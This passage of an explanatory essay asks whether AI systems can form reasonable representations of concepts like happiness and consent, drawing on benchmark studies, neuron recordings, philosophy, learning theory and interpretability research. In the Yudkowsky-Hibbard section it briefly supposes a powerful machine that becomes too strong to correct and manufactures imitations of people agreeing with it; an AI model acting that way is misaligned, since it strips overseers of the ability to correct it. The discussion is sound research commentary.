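A single model can also go from complete failure to complete success depending on its prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 out of 100 trials when the question came with instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result. When the same instructions were inside longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. The model clearly had the knowledge it needed, but whether it used that knowledge depended on text unrelated to cars.

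Misunderstandings can be more serious when an AI agent acts on a request. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy or avoiding an irreversible mistake. An agent could discover each requirement by exploring its simulated surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The exact figure deserves some caution because both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, and because other language models simulated the surroundings.

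Understanding a request also requires keeping track of what other people know. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), researchers gave models stories and asked what a character would do, given what that character could know. Weaker models tended to use facts the character had no way of learning. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better but still fell short of people. When asked to spot characters acting on knowledge they couldn't have, Gemini sometimes reported errors in stories that had none.

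### Do the gaps close or move?

Scores on ARC have risen quickly. The best program in the 2024 competition scored about 54% on the original puzzles, and an early version of o3 then reached 88% on a similar set. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported 62.7% for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. A shortcut that fits three example grids is less likely to work for a whole game, so success on ARC-AGI-3 is somewhat better evidence of a usable grasp of the rules.

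The sceptics' claims about what machines couldn't do have therefore held up poorly. Bender and Koller's octopus is a poor guide to what a language model can write, and the large gap in scores that Mitchell reported in 2023 had closed within two years. Her argument that a score doesn't show which concepts were used to achieve it has held up better. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models also overfit to the usual number code on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Researchers have found inconsistency again in newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But none of the studies described here tested GPT-6 Astra, and most of the models in the studies of potemkin understanding and convergence are now well out of date.

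Some gaps seem to be closing. Reasoning models contradict themselves much less than earlier models did, and a few models answer the car wash question correctly. But that question drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, so later models may have been trained on it. A model that has learned the answer may still miss an unstated requirement in another question, so a fair test would have to use requirements that nobody has written about.

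More capable models can also make new mistakes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models by altering definitions of technical terms and asking whether they were still correct. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model had rejected. Sometimes they noticed the problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. They also sometimes filled in the missing part themselves, as the car wash question requires, and so overlooked the error.

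These results show that a model can have a concept in one setting and fail to use it in another, and that a higher average score doesn't necessarily remove such failures, though they don't show that the gaps will last. Greater capability could even make the failures harder to find. Users will soon notice if a model misjudges a quarter of ordinary cases of consent, but a model that goes wrong only in a very long prompt or an unheard-of situation may pass every test its developers think of. They may then trust it with decisions where such situations come up.

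## What the brain shows about holding concepts in digital form

No amount of training or testing would give an AI a good grasp of happiness if a computer could not hold the concept at all. Some people suspect that it can't, because a computer stores only numbers and happiness doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that numbers can capture. The human brain provides an argument that it can:

1. People have the concept of happiness.
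2. Patterns of firing in their neurons carry the concept.
3. We can record such patterns as numbers, to any precision that matters.
4. So a digital representation of the concept is possible.

People often take the second step for granted. In *Your red isn't my red!*, Percy defends a version of it in which each abstract object a person can think about corresponds to a particular part of that person's brain structure. Percy adds that AI researchers often assume something like this without stating it or addressing the metaphysical problems that might undermine it.

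A neuron fires by sending out a brief electrical pulse. To illustrate the third step, suppose we record 100 neurons for one second and divide the second into 1,000 one-millisecond bins. For each neuron in each bin, we write 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't. The result is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, which is much smaller than a photograph on a phone.

Researchers can record more finely than this. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, sampled their electrode signals 28,000 times a second. But finer bins would probably add little, because a neuron's activity stays similar to itself for a while. Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, gives the time constant as about 5 milliseconds for a cell in the retina and about 350 milliseconds for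 one deep in the frontal cortex of a primate. Neurons are also noisy, and digits finer than the noise would add no information about the concept. A whole human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the same method would produce about 11 terabytes a second. Nobody can record that many neurons at once, because of the limits of electrodes rather than any problem with representing the activity as numbers.

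### Cells that respond to a person or a thing

Most of the direct evidence for the second step comes from people with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. Quian Quiroga and colleagues worked with eight such patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

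Researchers recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals they couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. Neuroscientists now call neurons like these concept cells. One unit fired at all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly or not at all at the other 80 pictures the patient saw. Another responded to the actress Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing, in costume as Catwoman, and when the patient saw only her written name. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its firing matched what the patient thought the building was.

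The brain more likely represents a concept with an assembly of neurons than with a single neuron. In this account, which *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* sets out, a face or a name activates part of the assembly, and this activates the rest. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each concept has its own neuron. Some units responded to two different people, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny fraction of what might make a neuron fire. The Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with her in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

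The 51 units responded to people, landmarks, animals and food, which all have a typical appearance. None responded to anything as abstract as happiness.

### Recording a hidden rule

Courellis was also the first author of *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), a study led by the Cedars-Sinai medical centre in Los Angeles. It looked for neural activity that represented something patients could not see. Seventeen patients with epilepsy saw four pictures, such as a person, a monkey, a car and a watermelon, and learned from feedback whether to press a left or right button for each. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button for every picture switched without warning. A patient who had worked out that there were two sets of answers could infer from one mistake that the correct buttons for the other pictures had changed too.

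The researchers tested whether the neurons represented something abstractly by training a simple linear decoder, a program that adds up the neurons' activity with different weights, to identify it in some conditions. The representation counted as abstract if the decoder also worked in conditions it had not been trained on. Courellis gives the example of pedestrians, who must look one way for traffic in some countries and the other way elsewhere. Suppose a decoder learns to use people's neural activity at city crossings to identify which kind of country they are in. If it also works at rural crossings, the neurons represent which side of the road traffic drives on in a way that doesn't depend on the surroundings.

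The researchers recorded 2,694 usable neurons in six brain areas. Only the hippocampus represented several features of the task abstractly at once, and only in sessions where patients made the inference. The abstract representation of which set of answers applied was also missing on trials where patients made mistakes. This makes it more likely that they were using the representation, but the evidence is correlational.

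Instructions could produce a similar pattern. Of the twelve patients whose progress the researchers could compare, three made the inference in their first session. The researchers explained the two sets of answers to the other nine during a break averaging about four minutes, and five of them then made the inference with new pictures. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists capture glimpse of how brain cells embody thought* (2024), the pattern was the same in patients who learned from words as in those who had learned by experience. The groups were small, and a rule about buttons is far simpler than happiness. But the rule has no shape or colour, and the recorded firing still represented it.

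### Decoding meaning

Other researchers have tried to decode the meanings of words from brain activity. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 133 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of ten people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. They sorted the words into nine groups by meaning, including one for states such as "happy", "hurt" and "sad". Nineteen neurons responded selectively to one or two of the groups. Using the activity of these neurons, a decoder identified the correct group for 31% of words it had not been trained on, compared with 11% by chance.

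The neurons' responses also differed more between words that sound alike, such as "sun" and "son", than between words with similar meanings but different sounds. When patients heard the same words in random order, the average selectivity of nine neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their response depended partly on the rest of the sentence. But "happy" and "sad" belonged to the same group, so even a perfect decoder of this kind couldn't tell which of the two someone had heard.

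Researchers have more recently decoded finer detail. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes recordings from eight patients during ordinary conversation. Researchers could use neural activity from just before the patients spoke to predict the meanings and grammatical roles of the words that followed, and to tell similar phrases apart.

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, produced whole sentences from brain scans of six people watching videos. He trained a linear decoder to turn the scans into the numbers that a language model computes for captions of the videos. A second language model then kept changing the words of a description until the numbers for that description matched those decoded from the brain. The right video could be identified among 100 from the final descriptions about half the time, compared with 1% by chance,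 and the method also worked when people only recalled the videos. To test whether the language models had supplied all the structure, Horikawa trained the decoder on captions with scrambled word order. The method then produced incoherent strings of words, so at least some of the structure must have come from the brain activity.

Some neurons also respond to context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, asked 16 patients a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?" and then showed them two pictures to compare. Of the 3,109 neurons, 597 fired differently depending on the picture and 200 depending on the question. Only 50 responded to particular combinations of the two. One neuron fired at a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired at any picture after the question "Older?". The experiment tested only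 a narrow kind of context, a question the patients had just read, and did not test context that goes unstated.

Successful decoding can also mean less than it seems to. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* distinguishes decoding the content of a thought from finding a statistical correlation between brain data and some feature of a person, such as tiredness. A device that guessed from someone's pulse whether they were happy might often be right, but that wouldn't mean the pulse contained the concept of happiness. The studies of words and videos go further, because they recover some of what people were hearing, saying or seeing, but they fall well short of recovering everything a person knows about happiness.

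### What a recording leaves out

If our 100,000 bits came from someone thinking about happiness, they would record one thought but not the ability to judge whether a stranger is happy, just as a recording of a pianist's keystrokes doesn't capture the ability to play a new piece. People also keep the concept while they sleep or think about something else, mainly in the strength of the connections between neurons, called synapses. The brain has about 100 trillion of them.

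The third step of the argument therefore has to be stronger. A computer would need to store the connections as well as the firing, and calculate how one pattern leads to the next. This is plausible because the connections are physical too, and computers can already simulate small networks of neurons. A few scientists, including the physicist Roger Penrose, believe the brain depends on processes no computer can calculate, but there is little evidence for this. Nobody has simulated a whole human brain, so the stronger step is an inference from what we know of physics and biology.

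The philosopher John Searle thought that even a perfect simulation of a brain would understand nothing, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down. In 1980 he imagined a man operating a system of water pipes with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows instructions for opening and closing valves until the pipes produce a good answer in Chinese. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the structure of the neurons' firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

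Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They think simulating a concept is more like simulating a calculator, which still gets the right answer, than simulating a fire, which gives off no heat. They often ask us to imagine surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person would go on talking about happiness as before, and it is hard to say which chip would remove the concept. Searle could insist that understanding had faded without anyone noticing. Even if he were right, the pipes would sort new cases of happiness exactly as the Chinese speaker would, so they would have a reasonable representation of the concept.

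A different doubt comes from externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there could have the same brain activity as someone on Earth but mean something else by "water". The patient who confused two buildings is a similar case from real life. The unit fired at both, and we can't tell from the recording that the patient was right about one and wrong about the other unless we also know which building other people call the Sydney Opera House.

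Externalists are right that a file on a disk doesn't determine what it refers to, but neither does a brain considered on its own. So externalism gives no reason to think computers are less able than brains to refer to things. A computer can also be connected to the world, through cameras or through the words of people who have dealt with happiness directly.

On the embodied view of cognition, the body matters in much the same way. Happiness involves a person's heartbeat, muscles and readiness to act, and the concept may partly consist in being able to feel or re-create these states. But the body affects the brain through nerves and chemicals, which a simulation could also represent with numbers. The embodied view is therefore a better argument against a machine with nothing like a body than against digital form in general. A machine without a body might have to learn about joy from descriptions.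 The Cedars-Sinai patients learned their rule from a description in a few minutes, but it is much easier to put a rule about buttons into words than to describe joy to someone who has never felt it.

### Why existence is not enough

If these replies work, a computer can hold the concept of happiness. But we can't infer that a particular computer will, since the same machine could run only a chess program. Knowing that a suitable representation exists also doesn't help much in finding one. Even one second of firing in 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and nearly all would be useless.

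To copy the concept of happiness from a brain instead, engineers would first have to find it. Researchers found the Jennifer Aniston neuron by showing a patient pictures and checking which neurons responded, so they had to know what they were looking for, and they found only one small part of whatever represents her. Engineers would also have to work out which connections matter, and these might do nothing useful without the rest of the brain. Copying the whole brain would avoid this problem, but it would also copy one person's prejudices and mistakes about happiness.

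Human brains don't get the concept by copying either. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that our genes couldn't directly specify most such concepts, even if doing so would help us survive. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that reads the AI's estimate of how many trees there are, because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will form or how the network will encode it. Similarly, the genome can't contain instructions for a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death, because it can't specify in advance where that concept will be.

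The genome can use signals whose location is predictable, such as those from the eye, so it could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Turner considers whether concepts might also form in roughly the same place in everyone, but points out that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit that detected the concept of a person in the usual place, people born blind should not care about others, but they do. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, then later lowered it to 3%.

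In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay that criticises this kind of argument, a reader compares our 25,000 or so genes with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The genome is too small to hold a complete wiring plan, since its three billion letters hold about six billion bits and even one bit per synapse would take 100 trillion. But genes can give general rules for growth, so they could still produce inborn circuits for a few important concepts. The essay takes its evidence from behaviour genetics, but people's values can be partly heritable without any gene containing a concept. For example, a gene might make company more rewarding and so lead its carriers to value friendship more.

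The most interesting replies to Turner describe how rough guidance could be enough. A newly hatched chick instinctively follows large things that move nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so it learns to recognise them and then follows only them. One reader suggested that people develop attraction, empathy and jealousy in a similar way, with a crude inborn detector helping the brain learn a more precise concept. Another argued that bodily signals provide much of this guidance. Animals' bodies regulated hunger long before they had a cortex, and a brain that learns to predict hunger will form a concept of food connected to it. Turner accepts that inborn signals guide learning, but replies that a chick's parents are easy to detect by sight, and that he knows of no evidence that the genome can locate abstract concepts.

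On either account, people learn what happiness is with some inborn help and without anyone writing out a definition. That is encouraging if we hope a machine could learn it too. But every learner we know to have succeeded had a human body, human feelings and years of other people's company, so we can't conclude from their success that a capable machine would learn the concept without these. Good learning can also lead to the wrong concept when the early guidance fails. A chick can learn to follow a person or a glider instead of its mother if that is the first large moving thing it sees.

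## How a system comes to form reasonable representations

If engineers could write the concept of happiness directly into a machine, they wouldn't have to worry that it might learn the wrong thing from examples, as a chick does when it follows a glider. But as Bostrom pointed out, they would first have to define happiness in terms of operations on a computer's memory. A philosophical paraphrase such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" would only give them more words to define. Justice, freedom and ecological balance raise similar issues.

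Hibbard came to accept that no one could write down an accurate summary of human values. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he compared the problem to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs that relied on those rules worked poorly. Programs that learned their own rules from large amounts of real language did better, and Hibbard expected the same of machines that learned what people value. He has turned out to be right about language, though learning from examples has its own difficulty.

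### Why examples don't settle a concept

Four pixels, each black or white, can form 2⁴ = 16 different images. Suppose we define a concept as any way of sorting these images into those that belong and those that don't. Each image can be either included or excluded, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts.

Suppose a teacher labels ten of the images. This rules out every concept that disagrees with any of the labels, but each of the other six images could still be in the concept or not, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the labels. For any one of those six images, 32 of these concepts include it and 32 leave it out. A learner that treats all concepts alike has therefore learned nothing about the other six images. Even after 15 labels, it could only guess at the sixteenth.

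*Magical Categories* gives the figures for a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, and the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of that. Each labelled photograph halves the number of concepts that still fit, but an enormous number would remain even after as many labels as people could ever supply.

Real learners manage because they have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Suppose one learner considers only rules that set a minimum number of black pixels, and another considers only rules about the colour of a single pixel. The teacher shows them an image with both top pixels black, which fits the concept, and an image with only the top right pixel black, which doesn't. This leaves the first learner with only the rule that at least two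 pixels must be black, and the second with only the rule that the top left pixel must be black. Both can now sort all 16 images after seeing only two, but they disagree about five of the other 14, and the two examples don't show which learner is right.

A learner with a limited set of rules can still do very well on ordinary cases. If it chooses among N rules and finds one that fits m randomly chosen examples, a standard result in learning theory says, with 95% confidence, that the rule is wrong about at most this fraction of new cases:

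(ln N + ln 20) / m

With a million rules and 1,000 examples, the fraction is about 1.7%. But the result assumes the new cases come from the same source as the examples. A learner trained on photographs of faces may sort new photographs of faces almost perfectly, but the formula gives no assurance about its accuracy on an object that no camera has recorded.

### The dispute over happy faces

Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's plan for machines that learn to recognise happiness because they might mistake a microscopic smiley face for it. *Magical Categories* illustrates the danger with a possibly untrue story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy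 days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

In a June 2006 email, Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs of tanks, would have made the same mistake. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, since any program can check whether two images have the same pixels. But it must also decide whether both count as smiles, and comparing pixels doesn't settle that. For example, someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though her smile is made of paint.

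Hibbard accepted this distinction, but he pointed out that people largely agree about how to classify things. He believed that human brains work by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He concluded that a superintelligence that learned this way would also classify things in line with the human consensus, at least if it was rewarded for agreeing with people.

Hibbard defined reinforcement learning so broadly that it included evolution and the scientific method. Human brains are just one kind of reinforcement learner under that definition, so the fact that they arrive at the human consensus doesn't show that all reinforcement learners do. People also start with similar biases because they have similar brains and upbringings.

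Hibbard had a better answer in his 2004 proposal, in which the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and people keep correcting it by agreeing or disagreeing. When it first encounters a molecular smiley face, someone can tell it that this isn't a smile. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the old plan. He thought that by the time the machine could make such things, it would be too powerful to correct, and that it might manufacture imitations of people agreeing with it. These are serious objections to using what the machine has learned as its goal, but they don't show that a learner that does receive the corrections will fail to form the concept.

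### How predicting text can help

More examples help only if they distinguish between rules that fit all the earlier ones. Ten thousand more photographs of tanks under cloud would not have helped the army, but a few taken in sunshine might have. Human writing is a good source of such examples because it covers many situations and expresses the same concepts in many languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reports a proposal from recent research that multilingual models map their input into a shared concept space, process it there, and then map the result into the output language. A rule that depended on the spelling of "happy" would be of little use for this, because other languages have different words for the same concept.

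Writers also choose their words according to the distinctions they draw, so a system that predicts the words has a reason to track the distinctions. For consent, this might happen as follows:

1. A model must continue the sentence "She signed the form, but the surgeon had lied about the risks, so the court ruled that her consent was". A likely next word is "invalid".
2. The model has probably never met this exact sentence, so it can't simply recall the ending. It will predict better if something in its internal activity depends on what the patient knew when she agreed.
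3. Training strengthens whatever improved the prediction. An internal signal that also helps with novels about blackmail and news reports about medical trials will grow stronger from all of them.
4. The model has a limited number of weights, so a single signal that works for all these texts is more economical than a separate rule for each.
5. The model can then apply the signal to a situation nobody has written about.

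There is some evidence that models form at least partly reasonable representations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models could infer a concept from its description, which is called a reverse dictionary task, and that the models' representations moved towards a structure that didn't depend on the particular context.

The same process can also produce a representation that is close to the human concept but doesn't match it. In most texts, a signature and genuine agreement go together. If they did in 99 of every 100 relevant passages, only one passage in 100 would train the model to tell them apart. The model also has to predict the many web notices under which visitors consent to cookies by continuing to read. It learns to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. A slave owner's letters, for example, may describe his slaves as contented. To predict both the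 letters and a modern historian's comments on them, a model needs to represent what each writer would call happiness, and something else must determine which version it uses when asked for its own judgment.

### What researchers find inside networks

If training produces internal signals like these, researchers should be able to find them, though rarely in single neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* mentions a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, and it can fit them in by representing each concept as a direction in its activity, spread over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

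For example, two neurons can represent five concepts if the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart. The strength of a concept is how far the activity points in its direction. If only "dog" is active, it has a strength of 1, its two neighbours have cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two have −0.81, so "dog" is easy to identify. But if "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and a text mentions a dog and a heart together, "dog" and "heart" each have a strength of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while "apple" has 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. "Apple" is then the strongest concept, although the text doesn't mention one. The arrangement works well only if few of the concepts occur at the same time.

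To recover the directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes as a pair of functions, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the network's activity x into a list of features f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from the list. In a typical version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

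where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term is the error in rebuilding it. The second term, with a weight of λ, penalises the use of many features at once, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific.

According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a small language model with 512 neurons and found a feature that responded to the word "God". The neuron that contributed most to it seemed, on its own, to respond mainly to text in foreign languages. When the feature was active, the model became more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". The feature looks close to the human concept of God but not identical to it, because it also covers the first part of "Godzilla".

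The near miss may come from the autoencoder, though, rather than the model. When the researchers increased the autoencoder's size from 512 features to 16,384, they found separate features for "the" in machine learning, complex analysis, and topology and abstract algebra, where they had previously found one for "the" in mathematical writing. They had enlarged only the autoencoder, so the language model must already have distinguished these subjects to some extent.

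Models also have features for more abstract concepts. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found directions for concepts related to human values in three families of language models. They tested seven types of value in 16 languages. But a direction for fairness could still misclassify unusual cases.

Another question is how much of a concept a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculate

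J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

This measures how a small change in the activity h at that layer would change the activity at the last layer, for the current word and later ones. They average over 1,000 passages to find what the activity disposes the model to say in general, rather than in any one passage. From J they get a direction for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". In tests across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

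They then divided the model's representation of each concept into a verbalizable part, which a combination of 16 word directions could reproduce, and the remainder. The verbalizable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size. Since the verbalizable part largely controls what the model reports, a model's definition of consent may be a poor guide to the rest of its representation.

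A model can also use a distinction without having the word for it ready to say. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model chose a suitable one, though "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. People use the grammar of their first language in much the same way. The researchers describe the basic lens as an imperfect tool. It can find only concepts that match a single token, so it would have trouble with "informed consent".

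### A small network that passes on concepts

A language model learns so much at once that it is hard to watch a single concept form. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a much simpler system called CATS Net. It learns a concept vector, a list of 20 numbers, for each category of picture. One module turns the vector into signals that strengthen or weaken parts of a second module, which takes in a picture and outputs yes or no. Given the vector for "apple", the network classifies a picture as showing an apple or not. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the vectors. Its accuracy on new pictures ranged from 86% to 100% across 1,000 categories.

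The researchers also tried fixed, random vectors. The network still got 94% right with three layers in each module, but only 79% with one. When the one-layer network could learn its own vectors, it got 95%. Good representations thus made up for a lack of capacity, which supports the idea that limited capacity leads a learner to form them.

To test whether one network could pass a concept to another, Guo and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on 100 categories and a "student" network on 99 of them. A separate network learned to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's. The student then received the translated vector for the category it had missed. Across 100 such pairs, each with a different missing category, the students judged pictures correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% by guessing.

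In another test, the researchers used word vectors, which come entirely from statistics about which words occur together in text. A network trained with the vectors for 99 categories could use the vector for the hundredth to judge pictures with 75% accuracy. Text therefore contains some information about what things look like that a system can use even if it has never seen an example of them.

The network's concepts resembled the brain's only slightly. Guo and colleagues compared how the network and the brains of 26 people represented the similarities among 95 objects. The correlation averaged 0.04 in a brain region involved in recognising objects. Noise in the scans limits any model's correlation to roughly 0.25, and a model built from people's similarity judgments reached only 0.056, so 0.04 is less negligible than it sounds, though still modest.

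CATS Net didn't have to discover its categories either, because people had already labelled the pictures. The part of the system that first processes the pictures had also been trained on human labels. The categories were all things people can photograph, so the experiment shows little about how a network would form a concept like consent.

### Training towards the human brain

A developer could make resemblance to the brain an aim of training. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *Concept Safety* (2015). Researchers would train a classifier to identify concepts from recordings of people's brain activity. They would then train an AI to make predictions in the usual way, but with the added constraint that the same classifier must find the same concepts in the AI's internal activity. In outline, training would minimise

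prediction error + λ × mismatch with human brain activity

where a larger λ gives more weight to the match. This would supply part of the missing inductive bias. Of the many concepts that fit the examples, the AI would tend to choose one organised like ours.

The proposal depends on the right recordings, which are hard to get. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, notes that many of the aspects of cognition most relevant to AI safety are still poorly characterised. Recordings also cover only the cases people thought about while being recorded. If nobody in the scanner thought about a molecular smiley face, an AI could match every recording and still misclassify the smiley face.

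It also isn't obvious whose brain the AI should match. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a reference island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists supposed the island was a refuge for emergencies, though it need not exist. Both groups understood sailing between islands, but they organised that knowledge differently. Sotala himself expected the brain's way of representing recent activities, such as abstract mathematics, to be far from the best. Forcing a machine to copy it could make the machine worse at mathematics.

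The same idea can be applied using people's judgments of similarity, which are cheaper to collect than brain recordings. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They collected judgments from people and language models about how similar various described actions were, and used these to give simple learning agents different representations of the actions. The agents then chose actions and received rewards based on people's ratings of those actions. Agents with more humanlike representations generalised better and explored more safely while learning. The result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, but the agents only had to choose from a list of short descriptions.

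### What "reasonable" can be tested to mean

During their dispute, Yudkowsky suggested that Hibbard require a machine to "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard offered the alternative "within the gamut of general human consensus". Hibbard's wording is easier to test because it allows for disagreement among people.

Suppose 100 people judge whether someone consented in each of 50 new cases, and at least 95 of them agree on each of 40 cases. On average, a person disagrees with the majority on at most two of those 40. A system that disagrees once or twice is about as reasonable as a person. One that disagrees eight times either has a different concept of consent or applies the same one unreliably. On the other ten cases, the system shouldn't be penalized for any answer that many people give.

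Test cases need to distinguish the concept from similar ones the system might have learned instead. A patient who signs a form after being lied to hasn't given valid consent, while one who agrees aloud with full knowledge of the facts may have given it without signing anything. A system that equates consent with a signature will get both wrong. Testers should also repeat each case in different wording and inside longer documents, since a model may apply a concept in one setting and not in another. If they can find the model's internal representation of the concept, they can change it and see whether the model's judgments change as expected.

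Even so, 50 judged cases are only 50 more labels, and many concepts will fit them all. A test like this can rule out only the near misses its designers thought of, unless they know enough about the system's inductive bias to say which near misses it is likely to learn.

In some cases, there is no human consensus for an AI to match. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. An AI could study any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her position. When the question came up, people who understood the words "alive" and "dead" equally well gave opposite answers. In such a case, a machine could at most be tested on whether it recognises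 that people disagree, and why.

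## How closely model concepts match human ones

Writing dozens of difficult cases for a concept like consent takes a lot of work, so researchers can test only a few concepts that way. To compare hundreds or thousands at once, they usually just check which things a person or a model treats as alike.

### Three ways to score a match

Suppose people rate how different three animals are from one another, and researchers measure the distances between a model's internal representations of the same animals. In both cases, a larger number means two animals are less alike.

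| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 2 | 1 |
| dog and cat | 3 | 4 |
| wolf and cat | 5 | 3 |

In an odd-one-out task, people see three items and choose the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) derives a model's choice from the distances between its representations of the items. The two closest items form a pair, and the third is the model's answer. Given a dog, a wolf and a cat, for example, both people and the model would leave out the cat if both found the dog and the wolf most similar. The model's score is the share of human choices it matches over many triplets, compared with 33% for guessing.

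A similarity matrix lists the distance between every pair of items, and researchers calculate how well two such lists agree. From most to least alike, people rank the three pairs 1, 2, 3, while the model ranks them 1, 3, 2. If d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and compares only which items are closest to each item. For both people and the model, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbour. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog for people but the wolf for the model. Two of the three neighbours agree, so the overlap is 0.67. This is weak evidence of similarity, because random distances would give 0.5 on average with only three items. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours for each, they would give about 0.01.

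The same model therefore scores 100%, 0.5 or 0.67 on the same three animals, depending on the measure. To interpret a score, we need to know which measure was used and what score to expect by chance.

The choice of items also matters. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third item is a table. If the third item is wine, milk may go with the wine instead, since both are drinks.

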